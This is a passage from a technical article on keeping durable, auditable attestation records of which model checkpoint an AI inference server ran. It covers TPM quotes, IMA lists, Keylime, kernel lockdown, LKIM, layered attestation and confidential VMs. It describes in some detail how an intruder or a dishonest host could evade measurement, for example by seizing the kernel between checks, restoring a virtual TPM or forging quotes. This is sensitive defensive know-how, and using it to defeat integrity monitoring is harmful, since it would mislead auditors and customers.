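Even a correct registration identifies only a TPM chip, because the endorsement key's certificate doesn't identify the machine that contains it. According to Keylime's security guide, Keylime doesn't check which machine contains the chip by default. Some manufacturers supply a second certificate with the machine's serial number, which Keylime can use. Otherwise, the company can record each server's endorsement key when the server arrives. It also needs to keep old versions of this inventory, because a repair can give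 a server a new TPM.

### What a transparency log adds

A signature does not prove when someone signed. In September, the company could write a runtime policy that approves only A, date it 1 March and sign it. To prevent this, Red Hat proposes recording the signatures on policies and registrations in Rekor, the transparency log of the Sigstore project.

A log like Rekor arranges the digests of its entries in a hash tree, much as fs-verity does with the blocks of a file, and signs the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 digests, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the root. As the log grows, a similar proof shows that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. Someone outside has to keep earlier roots for comparison, or the operator could show different trees to different people.

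The company can keep the policy private and publish only a signature and a digest. The log then proves that the policy existed by a certain date, but not that the verifier used it. For example, the company could log two policies on 1 March, one approving only A and the other approving A and B, and in September show whichever suited it better. An auditor should ask for every policy the company has signed and check them against the log. It also helps if each attestation record includes the digest of the policy the verifier used.

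### Replaying 12 March

Suppose that other records place the disputed answer on server 417 at 14:32 on 12 March, and that the verifier requested a quote every five minutes. Following Red Hat's procedure, the auditor would do this:

1. Find the records from 14:30 and 14:35, along with all the list entries since the last reboot.
2. Find the registration that was valid for server 417 at the time, check its signature against the transparency log, and take the attestation key from it.
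3. Check the signatures on both quotes with that key, and make sure that the random numbers are not repeats and that the TPM's clock readings are in order.
4. Replay the list against the quotes.
5. Find the runtime policy in force that day and check its signature against the log.
6. Compare the list with the policy and reach a verdict.

Red Hat says that a later check will give the same verdict as the original one. For a long list, this is true only if the auditor judges each entry by the policy in force when the entry first appeared. If the company approved a library in February and withdrew it on 5 March, the library's entry is still in the list on 12 March. A server that passed in March would then fail in September if the auditor applied the later policy.

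Server 417 passes because the company had approved B. This shows that the company followed its own rules, but the customer wants to know whether the server ran the tested model. The auditor therefore repeats the sixth step with a different policy, in which the only weight digests are the evaluator's digests for A. The server now fails because of B's eight entries. Red Hat calls this a "what if" check, and it needs no new data from the server.

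The company could also use these records to check how many servers would have passed a stricter policy. If someone discovers a vulnerability in a library, the company could find out when each server was first and last exposed, and how long servers take on average to get a fix. Red Hat suggests these uses. The first exposure is easy to find because the library's entry appears between two quotes. The last is harder to find because IMA adds no entry when a program stops using a file.

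A policy that approves only A has the same problem. If the company restored A on 14 March without rebooting, server 417 still fails this policy on 20 March because B's entries remain in its list. A report based on these lists would overcount the servers running B. Rebooting for each deployment or recording load and unload events avoids this.

Excluding files in Keylime is safer than excluding them in the IMA policy, except for constantly changing files, which still belong in the IMA policy's exclusions. If a company tells Keylime to ignore a directory, the entries stay in the archived lists, and an auditor can examine them years later. A `dont_measure` rule in the IMA policy stops the kernel from recording the entries, and no later policy can recover them.

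### Whether durable attestation is ready to use

Red Hat wrote in April 2023 that work on durable attestation was under way. The feature would start as an experimental option, and its designers hoped it would eventually become the normal way to run Keylime. It's unclear whether any company has since used it in production, so installing Keylime may not provide an archive.

The idea doesn't depend on Keylime's implementation, though. Quotes, start-up logs and IMA lists have open, standard formats, and Red Hat points out that other tools can process them. A company could save each reply as the verifier receives it and write or buy the replay software later, but it can't go back and collect missing quotes.

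### Moving entries out of the kernel

Once the archive holds copies of the entries, the company can use the Linux 7.2 feature that removes the originals from kernel memory. The administrator has to build the kernel with the option `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`, which is there to stop people from deleting the list on systems that don't save it properly. The Linux kernel documentation describes two modes.

In "staging with prompt", a program writes the letter `A` to a special file, and the kernel sets aside the whole current list and starts a fresh one for new measurements. The program reads the old entries, saves them, and writes `D` to confirm that the kernel can delete them.

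In "staging and deleting", the program reads the current list and selects how many of the oldest entries to remove. It writes that number, and the kernel immediately deletes those entries without confirmation.

The first mode is safer for an audit trail because the entries stay in memory until the program confirms. If someone starts a new kernel with kexec before then, the old kernel passes on the entries it set aside and the current ones. A crash still destroys the entries in memory, as it would with an ordinary list. The program should write `D` only after another machine confirms that it has a copy.

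The second mode can lose entries if two programs use it without coordinating. Suppose the list has 12,000 entries, and a Keylime agent and a backup script each save the first 5,000. The agent tells the kernel to delete 5,000 entries, which removes numbers 1 to 5,000. When the script sends the same request, the kernel removes numbers 5,001 to 10,000, which neither program has saved. If B's entries were around number 7,200, they would be lost.

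A replay from the start will then fail. If only a few entries are missing, the auditor can test a guess about what they were. Suppose exactly eight entries are missing and B's manifest and paths are available. Eight files have 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. If one of them makes the replay match the next quote, the missing entries were B's. With 5,000 missing entries, there are far too many possible orders to try.

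The company can limit the damage by saving the PCR value that the verifier reached in each replay. The auditor can check this value against the quote from the same time and continue the replay from there. The lost entries remain unknown, but the auditor can verify the later ones.

Whichever mode the company uses, something has to rejoin the exported pieces so that a verifier sees one complete list. The Linux kernel documentation advises keeping all the entries locally, even those that one verifier has already checked, because a different verifier, such as an auditor who arrives in September, may need them. But a local copy isn't enough, because root can delete it.

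### Storage for 1,000 servers

The archive is smaller than one might expect if the company stores each list entry only once. Assume that:

- the verifier requests a quote from each server every five minutes, or 288 times a day;
- a quote takes 2 KB with its random number, PCR value and other details;
- a server's list has 10,000 entries of 300 bytes after a reboot, which is 3 MB;
- each server adds 200 entries a day and reboots once a month.

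| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 576 MB | 210 GB |
| New entries between reboots | 60 MB | 22 GB |
| Lists after reboots | | 36 GB |
| Total | | 268 GB |

A year of records takes 268 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk, with copies elsewhere. Saving the full list with every quote would take 864 GB a day, or about 315 TB a year, nearly all of it repetition. A quote every minute would raise the yearly total from 268 GB to about 1.1 TB.

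Nobody can recover the weights from their digests, so if an auditor might want to run checkpoints A and B again, the company has to keep both. Together they take up 320 GB, more than a year of records from 1,000 servers.

### How long to keep the records

The legal minimum of six months is too short for the customer in the example. A sensible retention period depends on how long customers and regulators can wait before raising a complaint, which could be several years.

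The company also shouldn't delete records based on their age alone. Suppose it deletes everything more than two years old. A server that has been running for three years registered its TPM keys on its first day, so its registration is deleted, and the auditor can't connect even yesterday's quotes to a chip. The company could also delete an old runtime policy that is still in force. It has to keep each of these records for the full retention period after the newest quote that depends on it.

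Software changes can make old records unreadable. Another entry in GCVE (2025) describes how the registrar in Keylime 7.12.0 could not read database entries from earlier versions, such as 7.11.0, because it expected a different data type. Red Hat's *Rebase keylime in RHEL 9.7 to at least 7.12.x* lists a fix in version 7.12.1. This error was easy to notice because it made agents fail, but a similar one in an unread archive would go unnoticed. Once a year, the company should replay an old record on a fresh machine. It should also keep the quotes and lists in their original formats, outside any one program's database.

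### Who may see the lists

A measurement list is useful to an attacker. It identifies the exact version of every measured program, so it shows which servers have a known vulnerability. The file paths in the list may also reveal the names of customers or unreleased models.

Digests hide a file's contents only from people who can't guess them. If the company uses a model with openly published weights, anyone with those files can recognise their digests in the list. A short settings file is even easier to identify. If the only unknown is a number from 0.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, there are 21 possible files, and an outsider can hash them all. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each settings file and keeping that value secret until an auditor needs it.

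Red Hat calls attestation records extremely sensitive, but notes that sharing selected records reveals much less to an outsider than access to the data centre would. A company with 1,000 servers can, for example, share only the records of server 417.

The company can even hide parts of a list, because an auditor needs only each entry's digest to replay it. The company could black out the paths and file digests of unrelated programs, and the result would still match the quote. But then the auditor can't be sure that none of the hidden entries is for B. They could combine B's file digests with every path they can think of and look for the resulting entry digests in the list, but the company might have used some other path. An auditor who has to rule out B therefore needs to see the whole list, under whatever confidentiality agreement the company requires.

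## What a compromised kernel or disk does to the record

An archive of quotes and lists preserves what each server's kernel reported. The kernel computes the digests, writes the entries and sends values to the TPM, which extends its register with whatever it receives. The TPM can't check whether a value came from the right file, or from any file, and it can't detect a file that the kernel skipped. A valid quote therefore shows that the list matches the kernel's reports, but not that those reports were true.

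### A takeover between two quotes

Suppose server 417 is running checkpoint A on 5 March, and the verifier requests a quote every ten minutes. An intruder takes control of the kernel between two quotes.

| Time | Event | What the list shows at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The verifier gets a quote | All the entries up to 10:00 |
| 10:03 | The server opens a new settings file | The file's correct digest |
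| 10:05 | The intruder runs a hostile program | The program's correct digest |
| 10:06 | The intruder takes control of the kernel | Nothing |
| 10:08 | The server opens a doctored copy of A's third file | Nothing, or a false entry |
| 10:10 | The verifier gets another quote | A list that matches the quote |

The 10:10 quote passes every authenticity test. It has the right random number and a valid signature from the right chip, and the list replays correctly. The missing entry for the doctored file isn't suspicious either. If the server had reopened the genuine file, a standard kernel would have added no entry, because the list already had one.

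The kernel had already extended PCR 10 with the entries from 10:03 and 10:05 when the takeover happened, so they are safe from editing even though no quote covered them yet.

A reboot before the next quote would still destroy the entries made since the last one, because no copy exists outside the server. The company can reduce this loss by sending new entries to another machine every few seconds, even if it requests quotes less often. Without a later quote to verify them, those copies are only as reliable as an ordinary log, but investigators can use them as leads.

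*Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) describes a machine on which several components record their results in one shared register. An intruder takes over one component and uses it to record five good results for measurements that were never made. The resulting quote is identical to one from an uncompromised machine. IMA's list has the same weakness because PCR 10 is also a shared register.

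In practice, nobody may know that the takeover happened at 10:06. If investigators can say only that it happened between 5 and 20 March, the company can't rely on any entry the kernel made from 5 March on. Some of those entries will be correct, because the intruder may have had no interest in the model files, but an auditor can't tell which from the signatures.

### When the list shows how the intruder got in

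The kernel measures a program before running it, so the intruder's own tools may be the last thing an uncompromised kernel records. In the example, the hostile program's digest is not on the approved list, so the server fails the 10:10 check. Investigators then have a digest, a path and a ten-minute period to examine. The same applies if the intruder loads a hostile kernel module from a file and the policy covers modules.

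The list may show no sign of an intruder who exploits a program that is already running. A carefully built input can make a flawed program do things its developers never intended. The attack involves no new file and doesn't change the program's file on disk, so the program's entry in the list is still correct. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues explain in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* that a PCR reflects the state of code when the machine measured it, not when the TPM signs. According to the IMA documentation, IMA's threat model excludes changes to memory after a file's first access.

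This matters for an inference server, which accepts input from strangers all day and may run for weeks. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a computer that passes messages from a restricted network to a more open one. The computer starts new processes for each message and ends them afterwards, so if a malicious message corrupts the process that handles it, the next message still gets a fresh one. The programs are written in OCaml, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that such attacks exploit.

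An inference server can't reload 160 GB of weights for every request. The company could instead split the server into two programs. A short-lived one would receive each request and check its format, and a long-running one would hold the weights and accept only simple, fixed-format input from the first. This would reduce the risk to the program holding the weights but not remove it, and it wouldn't help once an intruder controlled the kernel.

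### Root, the running kernel and the boot files

Root cannot directly edit the list in kernel memory. But on many Linux systems root can load a kernel module, which has the full powers of the kernel. Unless the company blocks that route and others like it, an intruder with root can take control of the kernel.

| What the intruder controls | Effect on the record | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
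| Root account only | Can edit ordinary logs, add invented entries and use gaps in the policy | Entries for the intruder's tools |
| Running kernel | Can also leave out files that the policy covers | Possibly nothing in the list |
| Kernel file, changed before a reboot | Can do the same from the start of the new list | The start-up registers |

Changing the kernel file on disk has no effect until the next reboot. The bootloader then measures the altered kernel before starting it and extends a PCR with its digest. Once it is running, the altered kernel can send false values to the TPM, but it can't undo the extension that identifies it.

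To detect an altered kernel, the verifier has to request the start-up registers in the quote. Checking the `boot_aggregate` entry at the top of IMA's list is not enough, because the kernel writes that entry and an altered kernel could write the value the verifier expects.

Thomas and colleagues tested a stricter system, which signs its evidence with a TPM key that works only if five registers have the right values. Those registers cover the bootloader, the kernel and its start-up options, the first files it loads, and the policies of IMA and SELinux. The team recorded the values from a good start-up, then changed each component in turn and rebooted. Every time, the TPM blocked use of the key, so the machine could not sign anything that a verifier would accept. However, every planned kernel update needs new approved values, and the company still has to trust the firmware that runs first.

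Measured boot can't detect a takeover at 10:06 on a server that started with a sound kernel, because the start-up registers hold the same correct values before and after the takeover.

### Refusing unapproved files

IMA's appraisal mode would have stopped the hostile program at 10:05 with a "permission denied" error if a rule covered it. How well this works against root depends on whether the company uses stored hashes or signatures.

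With a stored hash, the kernel compares the file with a digest kept alongside it. This comparison catches changes made while the server is switched off. But when a program changes the file on a running server, the kernel normally updates the digest as the program closes the file, so root can change a file and the new version will pass.

If the company signs its files with a private key kept on another machine, root can change a file but can't sign the new version. The IMA documentation describes a rule that also prevents programs from opening a signed file for writing. Root can't simply add a new key, because the kernel accepts a certificate for checking these signatures only if it was signed with a key the kernel already trusts.

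With signature appraisal, the company no longer has to assume that root will leave the programs and weights alone, or that someone will read the list before an unapproved file does harm. It still has to assume that nobody changes the kernel's memory. According to the documentation, IMA won't detect an attack that turns off appraisal by changing that memory.

Appraisal also accepts any file with a valid signature. If the company signs A and B with the same key, the server can open either. An old version of a program with a known vulnerability will also pass if its signature is still valid. File names aren't part of the check, so A's third file would pass under the name of its fourth. The measurement list records both the digest and the path, so it's worth measuring files even when appraisal is on.

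### Keeping root out of the kernel

Linux has a feature called lockdown that is meant to stop even root from reading or changing the running kernel through the usual interfaces. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists what it restricts:

- Root can't use special files that give direct access to memory.
- The kernel loads only modules with a valid signature.
- Root can use kexec to start only a signed kernel.
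- Several ways of controlling hardware directly are unavailable, because a device could otherwise change the kernel's memory.
- Root can't save an unencrypted copy of memory to disk for hibernation.

Linux has had lockdown since version 5.4. According to the manual, it turns on automatically on common PC and ARM machines that start with Secure Boot. Distributions configure this differently, so the company should check that lockdown is on for each server.

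Lockdown keeps root users from controlling the kernel, so an intruder with root also needs a flaw in the kernel or in a signed module, or access to a signing key, to control it. Without lockdown, an auditor who learns of an intruder with root should treat any entries the kernel made after the intruder gained root as doubtful.

The kernel will load a module without the usual signature if the file passes IMA appraisal, so anyone who can sign files for appraisal may be able to get code into the kernel. A company that lets its deployment script sign new checkpoints could unintentionally give the script that ability. The company should use a separate key for model files and make sure that the kernel doesn't accept it for modules.

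AI servers also need accelerator drivers, which often come as separate modules. If the supplier hasn't signed a driver with a key that the kernel trusts, the company has to sign it. A flaw in that driver could give an intruder control of the kernel even though the driver's signature is valid.

### Read-only system images

*Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) shows that a compromised storage device can cause a program to use contents that differ from those IMA recorded. The defense is to check each block whenever the kernel reads it from the disk.

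fs-verity does this for individual files. A related Linux feature, dm-verity, does it for a whole disk partition, and Chrome OS uses dm-verity for its system files. To use dm-verity, the company builds a complete image of the operating system and its programs, computes a hash tree over it, and installs the image as read-only.

Bohling and colleagues pointed out that both features work only with read-only data and that neither used the TPM, so a remote verifier got weaker evidence than it does from IMA. Both can now be used with the TPM. IMA can put a file's fs-verity digest in its list and extend the TPM's register with it. For a system image, the company can include the root hash in the kernel's start-up options, which the bootloader measures.

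A verified image also makes the approved list much shorter, because one root hash covers every file in the image and replaces thousands of separate digests for the operating system. But the company has to build, approve and install a new image for every security fix. The company could put checkpoint A in its own read-only image or protect it with fs-verity, so that a new model doesn't require a new operating system image.

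With block checks, the company no longer has to assume that the disk returns the same data every time or that root hasn't changed the installed system since start-up. It still has to trust the kernel, which performs the checks, and the contents of memory. Logs, temporary files and other writable data remain outside the image. Root may also be able to connect another disk and load B from there, so the IMA policy needs to cover files on other disks too.

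Bohling and colleagues also suggest encrypting the disk in a way that detects changes. A compromised disk could still damage the data, but it could not forge valid data without the key. This suits writable data better than dm-verity, although encryption alone may not detect a disk that returns an older version of a block.

### Measuring the kernel while it runs

None of these defences shows the verifier whether the kernel is sound now. *Maat* (Pendergrass, Clemens and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three times at which a system can measure software. A TPM quote of the start-up registers covers the boot, and IMA covers the moment when a file loads. Other tools examine software while it runs, and the paper's example is the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM).

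LKIM checks whether certain parts of the kernel's memory that should stay constant have changed. It can't simply hash all of the memory, because much of it changes all the time. One part it checks is the table the kernel uses to find the code that handles each request from a program, since an intruder might redirect an entry there to hide files. It also checks other pointers to code and the loaded code itself. Thomas and colleagues argue that an intruder may get in through a flaw nobody has thought of, but has only a limited number of ways to stay in control afterwards.

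In one test, LKIM detected a module written to imitate a kernel attack at the first check after the module was loaded. This is useful evidence that the tool works, but it is only one ready-made example. An intruder who designs a change to avoid LKIM would be harder to catch.

#### Where the measuring tool runs

The version of LKIM in the 2026 study gets its information from the kernel it is checking, so a compromised kernel could give it false answers. IMA's appraisal protects the LKIM program from replacement, but IMA is part of the same kernel. The study showed that an intruder who compromises the kernel can turn IMA off. The intruder could then replace LKIM with a program that always reports a good result.

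Older versions avoided this by running LKIM in a separate virtual machine with read-only access to the target's memory. Thomas and colleagues recommend bringing that arrangement back for common virtualisation software. They also outline, but have not built, a version that runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host. In that version, LKIM could read the kernel's memory but not change it, and the kernel could not access LKIM's memory.

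When the measuring tool runs outside the kernel, an auditor no longer has to trust the kernel's report of its own state. The auditor does have to trust whatever isolates the tool from the kernel, such as a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and the tool's ability to recognise a harmful change.

Work on phones and small devices has gone further in this direction. In *PDRIMA*, Mao and Chang (2025) review several extensions of IMA and conclude that they still depend on a correct kernel. They also describe systems that check the main kernel from a protected area of an ARM processor, including one that moves IMA's measuring and appraisal there. But researchers have found vulnerabilities in the software that runs in these protected areas too, so Mao and Chang built a tool to measure that software. The tool itself relies on the hardware and a secure start-up. Each step moves the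 trust to a part that should be harder to attack, without removing the need to trust some part of the system.

#### What happens between checks

Even a perfect check covers only the moment it runs. Suppose LKIM checks server 417 at 10:00 and 10:10. If the intruder takes control at 10:06 and restores the kernel by 10:09, both checks will pass, but the entry that the kernel left out at 10:08 will be missing and nothing in the later records will show the gap. Thomas and colleagues accept that it is infeasible to establish whether a machine has always been in a good state. That limit is tolerable for deciding whether to trust a machine now, which is their purpose, but it is more serious for an audit trail, which is about the past.

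More frequent checks leave an intruder less time to take control and withdraw between them. The study tested intervals as short as 15 seconds. But IMA records a file when a program opens it, which takes far less time than loading a checkpoint. An intruder would need control only at that moment, and so could still act between checks 15 seconds apart.

### Why the order of measurements matters

A tool that checks the model's files relies on the kernel to read them correctly, and LKIM checks the kernel. Layered attestation combines the results from such tools so that evidence about each part comes with evidence about the parts beneath it.

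Suppose that an intruder already controls the kernel when the verifier's request arrives at 10:10, and that the kernel check takes five seconds.

| | Kernel first | Files first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10:00 | Kernel check starts | File check gives a false result |
| 10:10:05 | File check starts | Kernel check starts |
| To avoid detection, the intruder has to | restore the kernel before 10:10:00 and take it over again for the file check | restore the kernel before its check |

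An intruder's job is much easier if the tool checks the files before the kernel. The intruder can then control the kernel for weeks and only has to restore it quickly at the right time. If the tool checks the kernel first, the intruder has to compromise it again within seconds. Thomas and colleagues consider restoring a kernel much easier than compromising one quickly, because restoring it only means undoing earlier changes.

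#### The "recent or deep" theorem

Rowe turned this intuition into a theorem. Let t be the part we want to check, such as A's files. D₁(t) is the set of tools that measure t, along with everything those tools need to work properly. D₂(t) is the corresponding set for the members of D₁(t), one layer further down.

The theorem assumes that something has measured every member of D₁(t) before the measurement of t, and that no result shows a problem. If t is in fact corrupt, then at least one of these must be true:

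- **Recent:** an intruder corrupted a member of D₁(t) after its own measurement and before the measurement of t.
- **Deep:** an intruder corrupted a member of D₂(t) at some earlier time.

To prove this, suppose t is corrupt but its result looks good. Then some member o of D₁(t) was corrupt while t was being measured. An earlier measurement of o had given a good result. If o was sound during that earlier measurement, the intruder corrupted it afterwards, which is the recent case. If o was already corrupt, its good result was false, so some part that o's measurement relied on must have been corrupt. That part is in D₂(t), which is the deep case.

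On server 417, the file-checking tool and the kernel are in D₁(t), and LKIM is in D₂(t). To hide a doctored checkpoint, an intruder has to compromise the kernel or the file checker in the few seconds after they are checked and before the file is checked, or else compromise something deeper, such as LKIM. The deeper compromise is harder only if LKIM is better protected than the kernel. The theorem also assumes that no part depends on itself, even indirectly. This assumption fails when LKIM and the kernel check each other.

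Rowe also assumes, for simplicity, that a sound tool always detects a corrupt target. Real tools miss some corrupt targets, so the theorem describes the best case.

#### Proving the order to someone else

The verifier also needs evidence that the measurements happened in the right order. Rowe considers three ways to use a TPM to provide this evidence, each of which still requires the verifier to trust something.

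The simplest design puts all the results in one register, as IMA does. The register preserves the order of the entries, but any compromised component that can extend it can write entries for every tool. Giving each tool its own register prevents this, provided that the TPM controls who can extend each one. However, a single TPM quote then doesn't show whether the kernel check came before the file check.

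Rowe prefers to nest the quotes. After the kernel check, the TPM signs the result. The file checker puts that signed quote in its own register before adding its own result, and the TPM signs again. The second quote proves that the file checker recorded its result after the kernel check, but not that it measured the files after the check, because it could have measured them earlier and waited. Uncompromised tools therefore have to measure again whenever the layer below takes a new measurement. Rowe notes that this would be difficult to guarantee on an ordinary operating system, though SELinux policies can help.

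### The 2026 study with SELinux and IMA

Thomas and colleagues implemented these ideas on a standard Fedora Linux system with a software TPM. A program called the attestation manager receives the verifier's request and runs each measuring tool in turn, checking first the kernel, then the SELinux policy, then the application's configuration files and programs. The TPM signs the combined results with the key that works only after a good start-up.

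SELinux limits what each process can do, even if it runs as root, and the team configured it so that nobody can change the policy while the system runs. An intruder with root could still start programs, but could not alter the measuring tools or skip a stage of message handling. IMA's appraisal made sure that each approved program was the right version when it started.

The same approach could close some of the gaps in a model server's records. An SELinux policy could let the inference server read weights only from labelled, measured files and prevent it from making outgoing connections. Downloading B straight into memory without leaving an entry would then be much harder. If measured boot records the policy's digest, as it did in the study, an auditor can check the policy months later.

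A full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds for LKIM. With an attestation every 15 seconds, the computer processed 82,956 messages in ten minutes, 1.3% fewer than the 84,060 it processed without attestation. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer. These figures come from a four-core desktop machine that handled small files. At 2 GB per second, a model server could not hash all of A every 15 seconds, so it would have to use fs-verity digests.

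The team also used a program to search for every sequence of corruptions and repairs that would go undetected. With no restrictions on the intruder, it found successful attacks. It found none once the team ruled out four kinds:

- an intruder who can alter the firmware;
- an intruder who can change the IMA or SELinux policy on a running system without first compromising the kernel;
- an intruder who can compromise a part of the system during the few seconds of an attestation;
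- an intruder who exploits the way LKIM and the kernel depend on each other.

An intruder with any one of these abilities can defeat the attestation. The team considers it reasonable to rule out the first three. The last is a problem only because LKIM runs on the kernel it checks, so running LKIM in a separate, protected place should solve it.

With this design, an intruder who controls the kernel even briefly might also be able to sign false results after restoring it, which matters for long-term records. The signing key stays in the TPM, but any process that knows a certain secret can have the TPM sign with that key. The kernel can access the secret, so the intruder could copy it. An ordinary TPM quote is safer in this respect because the TPM inserts the register values itself. The company should therefore archive quotes of the start-up registers and PCR 10 alongside any signed results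 from other tools.

The study doesn't by itself provide an audit trail of files. *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, a set of slides on the project by Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, lists PCR 10 as currently unused, because the TPM key can't depend on a value that changes with every new file and can't be predicted. A company that wants to know which checkpoint it ran also needs IMA's list, and can store the result of each kernel check next to the quote from the same request.

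Rebooting from a verified, read-only image for every deployment also helps, because it loads a fresh kernel and removes an intruder who was present only in memory. If server 417 reboots on 10 March to load B, its record for 12 March depends on the kernel having stayed uncompromised for two days, rather than since the company installed the server.

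## When the host or the machine's owner cannot be trusted

### A TPM that runs on the host

Suppose the company rents server 417 as a virtual machine from a cloud provider. The provider's computer, called the host, runs several such machines, called guests, and its hypervisor shares the hardware among them. In each guest, IMA extends PCR 10 as usual, but the register belongs to a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip and often runs on the host.

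A measurement list is good evidence only if someone who changes the list can't also set the register to match. A host can do both, because it can read and write the guest's memory, which contains the kernel and its list, and the virtual TPM's memory, which contains the register and the attestation key. In the toy example with three-digit digests, the altered list produced 298 but the TPM had signed 356. A dishonest host would set the register to 298 and sign that. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent this, because the host can sign a new quote for any number it receives.

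The host can also restore a virtual TPM to an old state. A virtual TPM typically keeps its permanent data in a file on the host (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Encrypting the file hides its contents but doesn't stop the host from restoring an older copy. If the host saves the virtual TPM's entire state on 9 March and restores it after B has run, PCR 10, the TPM's clock and its reset count all return to their earlier values, so an auditor who uses the counts to look for hidden reboots will find none.

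Most providers have no interest in which checkpoint a customer ran, but an outsider who breaks into the hypervisor gains the same powers as the provider. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* counts the vulnerabilities in three widely used hypervisors over about ten years: 428 in Xen, 111 in KVM and 154 in VMware. A virtual TPM on the host works about as well as a physical TPM chip against an intruder who gets only into the guest, because root access in the guest gives no control over the host.

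### Renting the whole machine

A customer can avoid this problem by renting an entire physical server with its own TPM chip and no provider's hypervisor underneath. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* describes Bolted, a system for doing this. The customer runs the verifier, and the provider can't use software to set a chip's register to a chosen value or copy its attestation key.

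The chip doesn't prevent a previous customer or one of the provider's employees from altering a server's firmware before the next customer uses it. Bolted therefore puts each newly allocated server in an isolated network, called an airlock, until the customer's verifier has checked the firmware's digests. The server receives the keys to the customer's disks and network only after that check. Allocating and preparing a server took about three minutes, and attestation added roughly 25% to the preparation time.

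The customer still has to trust the provider with physical security. Bolted's threat model excludes attacks that need physical access, and assumes that no single employee has both physical and administrative access to the same server. The Bolted paper also notes that in 2019 there was no standard way to attest the firmware in graphics and network cards, which AI servers depend on.

Dedicated servers are usually less flexible than virtual machines, but this matters less for a model server, which may well need a whole machine for 160 GB of weights and the accelerators to run them.

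### Keeping the host out of the guest's memory

A confidential virtual machine is a guest whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. The two main versions for ordinary servers are AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design assumes a hostile hypervisor. The processor also detects attempts to swap the guest's memory pages or restore old ones, so the host can't rewrite the measurement list without being detected. The host can still pause the guest or switch it off, which leaves a gap in the record.

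Encryption alone doesn't tell an outsider what is running inside. For that, the processor computes a launch measurement before the guest starts. On AMD machines, a small security processor on the main chip loads the guest's initial memory one page at a time and updates a digest for each page:

D_new = SHA-384(D_old, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

This works much like extending a PCR, except that the result also depends on the address where each page is loaded. The guest can later request a signed report that contains this digest and 64 bytes of the guest's choice, such as a random number supplied by a verifier.

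Eisoldt and colleagues note that the launch measurement typically covers only the guest's virtual firmware. Measured direct boot extends the measurement to the kernel, its start-up options and the first files it needs, because the hypervisor adds their digests to a table inside the firmware. The measurement does not cover anything the guest loads later. Server 417 reads its checkpoint from disk long after launch, so its launch digest would be the same whether it loaded A or B.

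### Registers for what happens after launch

IMA's entries need a register that software inside the guest can extend and the host can't rewrite. Intel TDX has four, called runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), alongside the fixed launch measurement, MRTD. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, compare them with the registers of a TPM:

| What the register covers | TPM | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
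|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Firmware data and settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 | None |
| Kernel, first files and start-up options | PCRs 2 to 5 | RTMR 1 | None |
| Programs and files after start-up | PCRs 8 to 15 | RTMR 2 | None |
| Not assigned | | RTMR 3 | None |

The last column describes registers that the guest can extend separately. With measured direct boot, AMD's launch digest also covers the kernel.

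PCR 10 falls in the fourth row, so IMA's entries would go into RTMR 2. Eisoldt and colleagues instead describe RTMR 3, the last register, as the one for records made after start-up. Either register can work, but the auditor has to know which one the company used.

The guest would send a digest for each entry to the TDX module (Intel's software for managing these guests), which would extend the register as a TPM does, but with SHA-384. The auditor recomputes the SHA-384 digests from each entry's data and replays the list as usual. Intel's signed quote replaces the TPM's quote and has 64 bytes for a random number.

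The IMA code by Hallyn and colleagues sends its values to a TPM, so recording them in a TDX register requires an extra component. The best place for it is the kernel, which can extend the register before it lets a program use the file. An ordinary program that copied entries from the list into the register would be easier to write, but root could stop it, and a hostile program could start before the copier had recorded it.

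### A virtual TPM inside the guest

AMD SEV-SNP had no runtime registers when Rezabek and colleagues compared the two systems in October 2025. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* solves this by running a virtual TPM inside the encrypted guest, in a part that the guest's own kernel can't access. AMD's processors divide a guest into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. The system works like this:

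1. The hypervisor loads the TPM program at level 0 and the guest's firmware and kernel at level 1. The launch measurement covers the TPM program.
2. The virtual TPM creates a new endorsement key, using random numbers from the processor that the host can't influence.
3. It asks the security processor for a signed report and puts a hash of its public endorsement key in the 64 bytes.
4. It stores the report in the place where a TPM chip would keep its manufacturer's certificate.
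5. The kernel starts, and IMA extends PCR 10 in this TPM as it would with a chip.

The only part of Keylime that had to change was its registrar, which now checks AMD's signature on the report instead of a TPM maker's certificate. It also has to check that the request came from level 0. The kernel can request reports too, so without this check a compromised kernel could get a report for a key it had made itself.

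The kernel and the TPM exchange messages through encrypted memory, so the host can't alter a digest in transit. The hypervisor handles the switch between levels, but it can't suppress a message without halting the whole guest.

The researchers call their TPM ephemeral because it keeps no state after the guest shuts down. The host therefore has no old state to restore, but the audit trail loses the reset count. Suppose the company reboots the guest twice overnight, first to run B and then to return to A. In the morning the auditor sees a new endorsement key and can tell that the guest rebooted at least once, but not how many times. The archive also needs a separate registration record for every start.

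### What the large clouds offered in 2025

Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential virtual machines of the three largest cloud providers in March 2025. In all three cases, the customer still had to trust the provider.

| Offering | Where IMA's entries could go | Why the provider still had to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, SEV-SNP | Virtual TPM inside the guest | Microsoft kept the source code of that TPM and the firmware closed |
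| Amazon Web Services, SEV-SNP | Virtual TPM outside the guest | The hypervisor managed the TPM, and an Amazon tool modified the system image |
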